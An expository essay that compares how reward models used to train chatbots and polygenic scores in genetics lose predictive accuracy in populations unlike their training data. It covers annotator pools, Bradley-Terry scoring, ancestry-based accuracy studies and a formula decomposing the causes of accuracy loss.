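# How well reward models carry over across cultural populations, studied through the accuracy loss of polygenic scores

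## Polygenic scores and reward models: what each predicts and from whom it learns

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's responses by how much people would prefer them. Developers train it on choices that paid workers make between responses, then use its scores to adjust the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The workers are few and tend to come from a handful of countries, but the chatbots have users around the world. A reward model that predicts American choices well may predict Indian or Brazilian ones badly. A predictor's *portability* is how well it keeps its accuracy in a population that supplied none of its training data.

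Human genetics has a version of the same problem. A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as height or the risk of heart disease, from a person's DNA. Most of the people whose DNA was used to build these scores have European ancestry, and the scores are less accurate for everyone else. In people of African ancestry, they are only about a quarter as accurate as in people of European ancestry. Geneticists have measured this loss for many traits and have a formula for part of it, so polygenic scores may help predict what happens when a reward model is used for people unlike the workers whose judgments trained it.

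### How a polygenic score works

A genetic variant is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs, often by a single chemical letter. The different versions of the DNA there are called alleles. People have two copies of nearly every stretch of DNA, one from each parent, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given allele. An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies in a population, and it can be common in one population and rare in another.

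To find out which variants matter for a trait, researchers run a genome-wide association study (GWAS). They collect DNA and trait measurements from many people and estimate, one variant at a time, how much the trait changes on average with each extra copy of an allele. The effects are tiny. *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* (2025) gives the example of a height study in which an effect of 0.01 means that the variant adds 0.01 cm.

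The score adds these effects up. Kachuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Principles and methods for transferring polygenic risk scores across global populations*, define it as a sum of alleles weighted by their estimated effects:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here x is the number of copies of an allele that the person carries (0, 1 or 2), β is the allele's effect as estimated in the association study, and m is the number of variants. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025), for example, used scores with about 2.9 million variants.

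An association study does not show which variants cause the difference in the trait. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, a pattern geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. A variant with no effect of its own will therefore be associated with the trait if it usually occurs alongside one that does have an effect. Kachuri and colleagues point out that many of the variants in polygenic scores are of this kind. They predict well wherever they still occur alongside the variants that affect the trait.

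Even a perfect polygenic score would not predict a trait perfectly, since diet, illness, schooling and luck matter too. Heritability, the percentage of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, limits how accurately any polygenic score can predict it. Heritability is specific to a population and can vary with age, sex and social position even among people of similar ancestry.

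### How a reward model works

A reward model learns from pairwise choices. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected them. A worker typed a message to a language model, saw two responses, and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a second version of the task, the worker tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* response. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had workers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The responses on offer are the *candidate responses*, and the people who choose among them are the *annotator pool*.

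To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical tool that also serves to rank players from the results of their games. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if a is one point ahead and 88% if a is two points ahead. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change any prediction.

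The reward model itself is a neural network, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it puts out a single number. Training starts with poor scores and improves them pair by pair. For each pair the program computes a penalty, or loss:

loss = −log P(chosen response over rejected response)

Suppose the model predicts a 73% chance that the worker chose response a. The loss is 0.31 if the worker chose a and 1.31 if the worker chose b. The program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the average loss. Over many thousands of pairs, the network learns whatever features of a response go with being chosen, whether accuracy, politeness, length or a certain attitude to religion.

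The finished reward model then replaces the workers. A language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the original language model, because optimizing the score without limit produces responses that score well but that people don't like. No human needs to check individual responses at this stage, so training carries any errors in the reward model's predictions of what people want into the language model that everyone uses.

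Bai and colleagues found that the Bradley-Terry probabilities from a reward model trained only on helpfulness choices closely matched the workers' actual choices. From this they inferred that users would prefer the resulting system at a predictable rate "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". Portability concerns how well such predictions hold for users whom that distribution does not represent well.

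A polygenic score is calculated from a person's DNA, so it can give two people different predictions. An ordinary reward model takes only a prompt and a response as input, which means its prediction is the same no matter who is choosing. If most Americans prefer one response and most Indians prefer the other, the model has to be wrong about one of the two groups.

### Whose data goes in

Alemu and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 14% of participants in genome-wide association studies have non-European ancestry. The non-European share may be below 10%, since *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* puts the European share at 90.53% as of mid-2025. Navoly reports in *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics* that 86% of published studies used data from people with European ancestries. Even the European data is not fully representative, because volunteers in the UK Biobank, one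 of its main sources, are healthier and better educated than the average Briton.

"European ancestry" here means genetic similarity to a reference group, not race. Ancestry is continuous, and researchers draw the lines between groups for convenience. A difference in *average* score between two groups does not show a real genetic difference in the trait. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (2026) concludes that current scores have biases whose direction varies unpredictably across populations. Portability concerns how well a score distinguishes between people *within* each group.

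Annotator pools are even narrower. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, all in English, from 115 annotators, with one annotator per prompt. The true headcount is probably somewhat higher, since the demographic survey in Bai and colleagues covers 115 "general" workers and another 28 "select" workers who received the high-priority tasks. But at an early stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Most of the comparisons came from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers whom Anthropic recruited in the United States. Anthropic had also tried international workers and judged their data to be of considerably lower quality, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. It is unclear how much of that "lower quality" was carelessness and how much was different taste.

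With only one annotator per prompt, researchers cannot tell real disagreement from a slip of the mouse. The Anthropic dataset also does not record which worker made which choice, so nobody can compare the workers with each other. Disagreement did occur between the workers and Anthropic's own researchers, who agreed on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons.

OpenAI's pool of labellers for InstructGPT was no broader. It consisted of about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to "human values" at large.

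Both datasets are old by the field's standards, and broader ones now exist. Zhang and colleagues compare the Anthropic data with PRISM, which has 1,500 annotators but only 1% non-English comparisons, and with their own Community Alignment dataset, which has 3,603 annotators from five countries and 66% non-English comparisons. Even the largest of these pools is small next to those in genetics, where Alemu and colleagues had 162,963 people of European ancestry just to *test* their scores on. Both fields have relied on narrow samples, but those for reward models have often included only a few dozen people.

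### Measuring portability

Geneticists usually measure a polygenic score's accuracy by R², the share of the variance in a trait that the score explains. R² ranges from zero for a useless score to 100% for one that accounts for all the differences between people in the trait. Alemu and colleagues first remove the effects of age and sex, then predict the trait from broad measures of ancestry, and then add the polygenic score, taking the resulting increase in R² as the score's accuracy. *Relative accuracy* is the variance explained in the target population divided by the variance explained in the training population. If a score trained on Europeans explains 10% of the variance among Europeans and 4% among East Asians, its relative accuracy in East Asians is 0.4.

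The usual measure for reward models is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of human choices between two responses that the model predicts correctly. Random guessing gets half of these choices right, so a reward model with 50% accuracy is equivalent to a polygenic score that explains none of the variance.

For this reason one cannot simply divide one pairwise accuracy by another. A rough conversion is possible, though. Assume that the gap in score between two responses and the gap in how much people like them follow a joint bell curve centred on zero, with correlation ρ. Then

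pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and the variance explained is ρ². A correlation of zero gives 50%, as it should. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to about 10% of the variance, 70% to about 35%, and 80% to about 65%.

In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for the others, a ratio of 0.96. Converted to variance explained, the drop is larger, from about 42% to about 33%. That gives a relative accuracy of 0.80, though this figure is rough because of the error margins and the bell-curve assumption. The labellers all came from the same pool, so culture is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. A fair test of portability should therefore compare foreign annotators with *new* annotators from the home population,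 not with the people whose labels trained the model. Geneticists already do the equivalent by testing their scores on Europeans who took no part in the original study.

Accuracy can also fall below 50%, which means that the model scores the rejected response higher in most pairs. Bai and colleagues found accuracy much worse than chance when they trained reward models mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness and tested them on the other. R² would hide such a reversal, because squaring a negative correlation makes it positive.

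A result near 50% may mean that the model is wrong about the new population or that the choices are mostly noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models the second possibility with a parameter for the annotator's ability. When this parameter is zero, the labels are random and no reward model could predict them. *Label reliability* is the share of variation in recorded choices that reflects stable preference. It limits a reward model's accuracy much as heritability limits that of a polygenic score, and it too may differ between populations.

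### A comparison to be tested

No published work appears to compare polygenic scores with reward models. The nearest precedents compare genetics with machine learning more generally. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (2021) describes a polygenic score as a machine-learning task, with a person's DNA as the input and the trait as the output, and counts transfer to other populations among the field's unsolved problems. *Principles and Policy Recommendations for Comprehensive Genetic Data Governance* likens the people in an association study to a training dataset. Extending the comparison to reward models is new here and remains to be tested. The hypothesis is only that two predictors with narrow training samples may fail in similar ways, and it does not assume that preferences are genetic.

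The parts would correspond as follows.

| Polygenic score | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Participants in the association study | Annotator pool |
| Genetic variant | Feature of a response, such as length or tone |
| Effect of the variant on the trait | Weight that people give to the feature |
| Allele frequency | How often the feature occurs among candidate responses |
| Linkage disequilibrium | Features that occur together, so that one can stand for another |
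| Heritability | Label reliability |
| Genetic distance | Cultural distance, measured from answers to value surveys |

Some rows of the table fit better than others. A polygenic score is a weighted sum, whereas a reward model is a neural network with billions of parameters and no readable list of features. The row on frequency fits even less well, because alleles belong to the people whose traits the score predicts, while candidate responses come from language models and a developer can change them at will.

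If the comparison holds, reward models should lose pairwise accuracy steadily as cultural distance from the training population grows, just as polygenic scores lose accuracy with genetic distance from the training sample. They should lose some accuracy even between populations that care about the same things, because a feature that stands in for what people value in one place may not do so in another. The comparison would be of little use if a reward model trained on American choices did just as well in distant cultures, or if its failures were unrelated to cultural distance.

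## How much accuracy polygenic scores lose in other populations

Scores built on European data lose more than a third of their accuracy in people of South Asian ancestry, about half in people of East Asian ancestry, and more than three quarters in people of African ancestry. These averages come from *Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities* (2019), in which Martin, Kanai and colleagues tested scores for 17 body measurements and blood tests in the UK Biobank. The exact figures differ between versions of the paper. The journal's final text implies losses of about 37%, 50% and 78%, the figures Alemu and colleagues quote. In the accepted manuscript, accuracy is 1.7, 2.5 and 4.9 times lower than in Europeans, or losses of about 41%, 60% and 80%.

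Martin and colleagues tested whether these traits are just harder to predict outside Europe by running association studies of identical size in Britain and Japan. Each set of scores predicted better in the population that had supplied its data, whether British or Japanese. Neither set did well in British people of African descent.

The two countries' data differ in other ways, though. The Japanese participants were hospital patients, while the UK Biobank's were relatively healthy volunteers. Any comparison across biobanks mixes the effects of ancestry with those of differences in recruitment, in how clinics measure a trait and in how laboratories read DNA.

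Privé and colleagues (2022), in *Portability of 245 polygenic scores when derived from the UK Biobank*, avoided much of this problem by using a single biobank. They built scores for 245 traits from 391,124 people of UK ancestry, then tested them on other participants, grouped by ancestry at roughly the level of countries. The scores were still less accurate in the other groups, even though everyone lived in Britain and had gone through the same measurements and DNA analysis.

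| Ancestry of the people tested | Accuracy relative to UK ancestry |
|---|---|
| Polish | 94% |
| Ashkenazi Jewish | 86% |
| Italian | 86% |
| Iranian | 72% |
| Indian | 65% |
| Chinese | 49% |
| Caribbean | 25% |
| Nigerian | 18% |

Even within a single biobank, British people of Nigerian and of Polish ancestry may differ in diet, income and how long their families have been in the country. But differences in equipment or in the definition of a trait can hardly explain the results in the table. The averages are also close to those Martin and colleagues found with far fewer traits.

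Some individual traits differed greatly from these averages. The score for bilirubin, a substance in the blood, kept most of its accuracy in every group except people of Chinese ancestry. A single variant accounts for about 30% of the variance in bilirubin, and it is rarer in China. The score for dark hair correlated with actual hair colour at 0.42 in people of UK ancestry, but had no detectable correlation in people of Chinese or Nigerian ancestry, nearly all of whom have dark hair.

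### A gradual decline

In the table, accuracy falls with distance from Britain, starting within Europe. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, replaced the groups with a genetic distance for each person. They used principal component analysis, which condenses hundreds of thousands of genetic variants into a few main directions in which people's DNA differs. A person's genetic distance is how far they lie from the centre of the training sample along these directions.

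Ding and colleagues trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 white British people and applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles. They used each patient's DNA to estimate how accurate each score would be for that patient. The correlation between genetic distance from the training population and estimated accuracy averaged −0.95 across the traits. It was weakest, at −0.71, for lipoprotein(a), a blood fat that depends on only a few variants, because distance computed from the whole genome is a poor measure of differences in those variants.

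Accuracy also declined within groups that geneticists usually treat as uniform. Among patients of European ancestry, estimated accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the nearest tenth. The nearest tenth of Hispanic patients had about the same accuracy as the most distant tenth of Europeans. About 6% of the patients did not fit any of the usual ancestry groups, so a table of group averages would have omitted them.

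Accuracy depends on genetic distance from the training data, whichever population that data comes from. When Ding and colleagues trained scores for simulated traits on people of Nigerian and Caribbean ancestry, accuracy fell with distance from those people.

These are estimates of how accurate a score should be. In *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, Saunders, Vrieze and Liu (2026) measured accuracy directly by comparing scores with people's reported smoking and drinking. They sorted about 210,000 Americans into 20 bins by genetic distance. For a score that predicts whether someone has ever smoked regularly, the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.96. Among Americans of European ancestry, the score explained 12.7% of the variance in the nearest tenth and 8.7% in the most distant tenth. This loss of nearly a third is about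 twice the average that Ding and colleagues estimated, but it is for a single trait.

### Why distance barely predicts one person's error

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*. They built scores for 15 traits from 336,923 white British people and tested them on 69,500 other participants in the UK Biobank. They measured genetic distance on a scale where the average person in the training sample is at 1, Han Chinese people from Beijing average about 102 and Yoruba people from Nigeria average about 193. For each person tested, they squared the difference between the predicted and actual trait values. Genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in these squared errors for height.

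Wang and colleagues also measured deprivation with the Townsend index, which rates how poor a person's neighbourhood is. Deprivation explained about as much of the variation in error as genetic distance did, and more for most of the traits, but never more than 0.53%. Average error rose steadily with deprivation in 11 of the 15 traits.

The correlation of −0.95 and the explained share of 0.51% can both be right because they describe different quantities. Ding and colleagues calculated *expected* accuracy from a person's DNA, without looking at the person's actual trait. They assumed that a variant has the same effect in everyone, so they describe their figures as an upper bound. Wang and colleagues measured the actual error, most of which comes from things no polygenic score contains, such as childhood illness, diet and chance.

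A score can lose most of its accuracy in a distant group even when group membership explains little of the variation in individuals' squared errors. Suppose a score explains 20% of a trait's variance in a nearby group and 5% in a distant one, a loss of three quarters of its accuracy. If the trait's variance is 1 in both groups, the average squared error is 0.80 in the nearby group and 0.95 in the distant one. If the errors follow a bell curve, the variance of the squared errors is twice the square of their average, or 1.28 and 1.81. With equally many people in each group, group membership explains about 0.4% of the variation in squared error.

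So a figure of 0.51% is compatible with a severe loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues found such a loss when they sorted people into 250 bins by genetic distance and calculated the variance explained within each. For height, accuracy fell almost without interruption as distance grew. Ding and colleagues found the same with measured height in Los Angeles, where the correlation between distance and accuracy across bins was −0.92. Genetic distance predicts how well a score works for a group much better than it predicts the size of the error for one patient. A tiny percentage for deprivation can likewise accompany a real difference in average error.

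### Some traits carry over much worse than others

Researchers still disagree about whether the decline is similar for every trait. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of scores for white blood cell counts dropped to near zero at short distances from the training sample. For weight and body fat, accuracy was highest at intermediate distances.

The white blood cell result is hard to explain as noise. Wang and colleagues used their test sample to re-estimate the effects of the variants in the score for lymphocytes, one type of white blood cell. Even in the half of the sample closest to the training data, 31.7% of the variants had an effect in the opposite direction from the original estimate, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a blood fat with similar heritability. The researchers suspect that the genetics of immunity changed quickly as populations encountered different diseases,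 but they have not shown this.

The method of Ding and colleagues could not have detected such a collapse, because it assumes that effects are the same everywhere. They give the example of Duffy-null, a variant that strongly affects the number of neutrophils, another type of white blood cell, in people of African ancestry. The variant is so rare among white British people that it was missing from the training data, so the estimated accuracy for African Americans is too high.

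Polygenic scores for behaviour may lose more accuracy across populations than scores for physical traits. Alemu and colleagues compared types of trait in the UK Biobank and found the lowest relative accuracy for cognition and education, at 0.43 in people of South Asian ancestry, 0.15 in people of East Asian ancestry and 0.12 in people of African ancestry. For blood tests and similar measures, the figures were 0.65, 0.62 and 0.36 respectively. The smoking and drinking scores that Saunders and colleagues tested kept less than 4% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry.

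| Study | Traits | South Asian | East Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues, final text | 17 body and blood measures | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| Privé and colleagues | 245 of many kinds | 65% (Indian) | 49% (Chinese) | 18% (Nigerian) |
| Alemu and colleagues, body of the paper | 47 health, behavioural and social traits | 54% | 31% | 28% |
| Saunders and colleagues | 5 smoking and drinking traits | not tested | 23% (2 traits) | 4% |

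The abstract of the paper by Alemu and colleagues has slightly different averages from its body: 51%, 37% and 24%.

The ranking of trait types is less secure than the table may suggest. In the UK Biobank, psychiatric traits had the highest relative accuracy in African ancestry, at 0.88, but the margin of error ran from below zero to almost two. The high figure was largely due to schizophrenia, which was more common among the participants of African ancestry and which the score predicted better in that group. When Alemu and colleagues analysed an American study of people over 50, psychiatric traits came last, at 0.08, below education, which had been last in the UK Biobank. The evidence supports large differences in portability between traits, with scores for behaviour often doing badly, but it does not support a fixed order.

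The loss of accuracy also depends on how researchers build the score. In the UK Biobank, Alemu and colleagues found that an ordinary score for body mass index kept only 5% of its accuracy in people of African ancestry, while a score from a family-based association study kept 34%. Family-based studies rely on genetic differences between close relatives, which avoids some misleading associations in the wider population. For most other traits, the two kinds of score did not differ reliably in how much accuracy they kept.

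Drinking is the clearest example of a trait with a cause that the training data cannot reveal. A variant in the gene *ALDH2* changes how the body processes alcohol and has a large effect on how much people drink. It is common in East Asia and extremely rare elsewhere. Saunders and colleagues found that a score trained on East Asians far outperformed every other drinking score, but only in East Asians. The European study had more than 2.4 million participants, against about 161,000 in the East Asian one, but its size did not help because hardly any of its participants carried the variant.

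### The answer depends on the measure

Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy can fall by one measure and rise by another. For triglycerides and white blood cell counts, the scores explained almost none of the variance far from the training sample, yet their average squared error was lower there. This can happen when a trait varies less in the distant group. If everyone in a group is nearly the same height, guessing the average for everyone gives small errors but explains none of the differences in height.

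For diseases, doctors care about recall, the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and precision, the share of flagged people who have it. High recall matters when a treatment is safe and cheap, because missing a patient is then worse than treating a healthy person, while high precision matters when a treatment is risky. Wang and colleagues flagged everyone whose diabetes score was above a cut-off that worked well in the training sample. As genetic distance grew, precision for type 2 diabetes stayed about the same and recall went up. For asthma, the two measures moved together.

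Recall can rise without the score getting better at telling patients from healthy people. A test that flags everyone has a recall of 100%. If scores drift upwards with genetic distance, more people cross the cut-off and the test catches more cases for that reason alone. Ding and colleagues found that scores rose or fell with genetic distance for 82 of their 84 traits, and for 30 traits they moved in the opposite direction from the trait. Wang and colleagues did not establish whether drift explains the diabetes result.

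### Losses inside a single group

The accuracy of polygenic scores can vary widely even among people of similar ancestry. In *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020) divided 337,536 white British participants in the UK Biobank by sex, age or deprivation. The score for diastolic blood pressure explained 1.15 times as much variance in women as in men. The score for body mass index explained 1.4 times as much in the youngest quarter as in the oldest. For years of schooling, accuracy was twice as high in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived, a gap as large as the average one between Europeans and East Asians.

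The size of the gaps depended on who was in the training sample. The blood pressure score just described was more accurate for women even though it was trained on equal numbers of men and women. When Mostafavi and colleagues trained on women alone, the advantage for women grew to 1.35. When they trained on men alone, the score was about equally accurate for both sexes but somewhat less accurate overall, and the gap narrowed mostly because accuracy fell for women.

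The variants' effects seemed to be similar in relative size across subgroups, but larger overall where the score was more accurate. Differences in how much people's environments vary could not alone explain the pattern.

Mostafavi and colleagues chose these three traits because earlier research had suggested such differences, so their results show that large gaps exist but not how common they are. The schooling result is also harder to interpret because schooling affects how well off people are as adults, so dividing adults by deprivation also divides them, in part, by schooling. This narrows the range of schooling within each group and can change how much variance the score explains.

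### What to look for in reward models

The genetic results suggest how large a loss to look for in reward models. Suppose that a reward model with InstructGPT's 69.6% pairwise accuracy for new labellers lost as much explained variance as polygenic scores do in the final figures from Martin and colleagues. By the bell-curve conversion, its accuracy would fall to about 65% with the South Asian loss, 63% with the East Asian loss and 59% with the African loss. A drop of only seven points, from 70% to 63%, means that the model explains half as much of the variation in people's preferences.

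Researchers would see a gradual decline only if they tested many populations and plotted accuracy against cultural distance. Comparing Americans with everyone else would hide it. They would also need to average over many choices. If accuracy were 70% in one country and 60% in another, the annotator's country would explain only about 1% of the variation in whether the model got a given choice right, despite the 10-point gap in accuracy.

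The study by Privé and colleagues suggests giving annotators everywhere the same prompts, responses and instructions, so that differences in the task are not mistaken for differences in preference. The British-Japanese comparison suggests training a second model on the other population's choices, using the same number from each population. If Indian choices are noisier than American ones, both models should do worse in India. If Indians want different things, the model trained on Indian choices should do better there than the one trained on American choices.

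Accuracy loss could vary as much across topics as it does across traits. A reward model might carry over well for programming questions and badly for questions about religion or family, and one overall accuracy figure would hide this. The loss could also depend on how accuracy is measured. A reward model that ranks ordinary responses correctly might still miss the few that people in another country find offensive, much as precision and recall can differ for a disease.

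Accuracy also needs to be checked across groups within the home population. If a reward model trained on American choices predicts the choices of young graduates much better than those of older people without degrees, a single American average is a poor baseline for measuring how much accuracy the model loses abroad.

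## Why accuracy is lost: a formula from genetics applied to reward models

A polygenic score can lose accuracy in another population because the variants have different effects there, or because the variants in the score are less correlated with the ones that affect the trait. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) derived a formula that separates these and other causes in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*. A similar formula for reward models would help developers decide whether to recruit different annotators or collect different responses.

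### The genetic formula

The formula predicts relative accuracy by multiplying four terms:

relative accuracy ≈ ρ² × (h₂² / h₁²) × L² × V

The subscript 1 stands for the training population and 2 for the target population.

The effect correlation, ρ, measures how similar the causal variants' effects are in the two populations. The formula squares ρ, so a correlation of 0.8 leaves 64% of the accuracy.

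The second term is the ratio of the heritabilities. If genetic differences account for 40% of a trait's variation in the training population and 30% in the target population, the score keeps three quarters of its accuracy. Even if the biology is identical in both populations, a more varied environment can lower heritability by adding variation that no polygenic score can predict. Wang, Lin and colleagues give this as one reason not to attribute every fall in R² to ancestry.

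The other two terms cover linkage and allele frequency:

L = Σ r₁r₂√(v₂/v₁) / Σ r₁²

V = Σ v₁β² / Σ v₂β²

The sums run over the variants in the score. For each variant, r is its correlation with a nearby causal variant and β is its estimated effect. If p is the allele's frequency, v = p(1 − p) measures how much the variant differs between people. It is highest when p is 1/2 and zero when the allele is absent. V is the variance of the score in the training population divided by its variance in the target population.

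With a single variant, the allele frequencies cancel out and L² × V reduces to r₂²/r₁², which isolates the effect of linkage. Wang, Guo and colleagues give the example of a variant whose squared correlation with the causal variant is 0.8 in the training population and 0.6 in the target population. This variant explains 25% less of the variation in the target population, even though the causal variant has the same effect in both. With many variants, some can make the score less accurate. If an allele usually accompanies one version of the causal variant in Europe and the other version elsewhere, the product r₁r₂ is negative and cancels out part of what the rest of the score contributes.

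Differences in allele frequency reduce accuracy when they are uneven across variants. Suppose that every scored variant is causal and that all contribute equally in the training population. If half of them are absent from the target population and the rest are unchanged, L² × V is 0.5. If half of them have only a quarter of the variation they have in the training population, it is 0.9. If all of them lose the same proportion, it stays at 1, because a general fall in genetic variation changes the heritability ratio instead.

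Frequency also limits which variants a score can contain. *Population differentiation of polygenic score predictions under stabilizing selection* points out that an association study can detect a variant only if it varies among the people in the study. In *Divergence in polygenic score predictions among populations*, Coop calculates how well a score predicts the genetic part of a trait in the simple case where the scored variants are causal and have the same effects everywhere. The accuracy equals the share of the target population's genetic variance that comes from the scored variants. Variants that differ only among people in the target population contribute to the trait but not to the score.

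The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Effects add up, without interactions between variants.
- Both populations have the same causal variants. A variant that matters in only one of them counts as having no effect in the other.
- Each causal variant explains the same amount of variance, whatever its frequency.
- The score contains only independent variants with strong statistical evidence behind them, and all of these are reasonably common in every population.

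Most causal variants are unknown, so Wang, Guo and colleagues averaged over candidates. The candidates were all variants that were within 100,000 DNA letters of a scored variant and had a squared correlation with it above 0.45.

The researchers tested the formula on simulated traits assigned to 351,983 real participants in the UK Biobank. Causal effects and heritability were the same in every ancestry group, so only differences in linkage and allele frequency could reduce accuracy. The scores kept about 91% of their accuracy in people of South Asian ancestry, 77% in people of East Asian ancestry and 46% in people of African ancestry. The formula's predictions were within about five percentage points of these results. When the researchers dropped the assumption that all causal variants explain equal variance, the formula underestimated accuracy, by up to 8.5 points for African ancestry.

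Linkage caused most of the accuracy loss in these simulations. A version of the formula that ignored linkage, by treating the scored variants as the causal ones, predicted about twice the true accuracy for African ancestry.

### How much of the loss linkage and frequency explain

With real traits, researchers can calculate what linkage and frequency alone should do to a score and compare this with the actual loss:

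share of loss explained = (1 − expected relative accuracy) / (1 − observed relative accuracy)

Wang, Guo and colleagues did this for eight traits and diseases, including height, cholesterol and asthma. Alemu and colleagues applied the method to their wider range of traits. Because their scores also included variants with weaker evidence, they took candidate causal variants from around the top 10,000 independent variants for each trait. They also estimated heritability separately in each ancestry group instead of assuming it was equal.

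| Ancestry | Expected relative accuracy from linkage and frequency | Observed relative accuracy | Share of loss explained, Alemu and colleagues | Share of loss explained, Wang, Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 87% | 54% | 25% | 37% |
| East Asian | 79% | 31% | 34% | 57% |
| African | 36% | 28% | 82% | 86% |

The first two columns of numbers are from Alemu and colleagues. The shares are averages over traits with a clear loss of accuracy, so they differ slightly from what the formula gives for the average accuracies.

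Because the terms multiply, a severe loss from linkage leaves less accuracy for anything else to remove. Effects and heritability can therefore still matter in people of African ancestry, despite the 82%. Dividing observed by expected accuracy gives a fairer comparison. By this rough calculation, the other causes together leave 78% of the expected accuracy in African ancestry, 62% in South Asian ancestry and 40% in East Asian ancestry. If heritabilities were equal, these figures would correspond to effect correlations of about 0.88, 0.79 and 0.63.

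The East Asian figure is surprisingly low. Wang, Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that found large genetic correlations between Europeans and other groups, and conclude that populations mostly share the causal variants behind common genetic variation. Lower heritability could explain part of the gap, and so could the formula if it underestimates linkage losses in scores with millions of variants. The sample was also small, with 2,216 people of East Asian ancestry.

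For height in people of African ancestry in the UK Biobank, linkage and frequency explained about 83% of the accuracy loss, and adding heritability raised this to nearly 100%. For most other traits, the heritability estimates were too imprecise to use.

Some shares exceed 100%, meaning that a score was more accurate than expected from linkage and frequency. For LDL cholesterol in people of African ancestry, Alemu and colleagues found a share well above 100%, even after they accounted for heritability. A single variant may be partly responsible. Wang, Guo and colleagues found one that has a large effect on LDL and a frequency of 3% in Europeans and 16% in Africans. Removing it from their score cut relative accuracy in people of African ancestry from 40% to 16%.

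The share of the loss that linkage and frequency explain also depends on the type of trait. In East Asian ancestry, it was 47% for blood tests and similar measures, but 26% for traits related to fertility and sexual development. In South Asian ancestry, it was 36% for blood measures and 18% for substance use. Alemu and colleagues suspect that behavioural traits depend more on culture and social circumstances, which can change how genes affect them. Preferences between AI responses are also behaviour, but this is only a weak reason to expect the same pattern.

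### The same four terms in a reward model

Suppose that a reward model scores a response by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. For two responses, let d₁ be the difference in the first feature, d₂ the difference in the second, and so on. The gap between the model's scores is then

s = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ

and the gap in how much a person likes the two responses is

t = u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + uₘdₘ + noise

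The model's weights are w and the person's are u. The person picks the first response when t is above zero. The noise is anything that would make the same person choose differently on another day, such as a lapse of attention.

This simplification is defensible. The last layer of a typical reward model does compute a weighted sum, although its inputs are thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. Short lists of readable features can also explain much of what people prefer. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders, which break a text's numerical representation into separate features, to find out what people's choices depend on. In seven datasets, a small number of understandable features accounted for most of the preference signal the researchers were trying to explain. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports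 that five to ten concepts, such as a response with several paragraphs and headers, accounted for much of the signal in six datasets.

The squared correlation between s and t is the share of variance in people's preferences that the model explains. It is the product of two quantities: the squared correlation between the model's score gap and the stable part of the preference, and label reliability. If the model has learned the home population's weights perfectly and people abroad judge comparable pairs, the relative accuracy is

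ρ² × (reliability abroad / reliability at home)

which matches the first two terms of the genetic formula.

ρ is the correlation between the two populations' stable preferences over the test pairs. Suppose people at home weight accuracy at 2 and politeness at 1, and people abroad do the reverse. If the two features vary equally and independently, ρ is (2×1 + 1×2)/5, or 0.8. Although both populations like both features, the model explains only 64% (ρ²) as much of the variance abroad as it does at home.

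The linkage term corresponds to proxy features in a reward model. Suppose that annotators want correct answers, but the model has learned to reward citations because correct answers in the training data tend to have them. If the squared correlation between citations and correctness is 0.8 in English responses and 0.6 in Hindi ones, the model loses a quarter of its explained variance in Hindi. The arithmetic is the same as for the genetic variant, and the loss can occur even if English and Hindi annotators have the same preferences.

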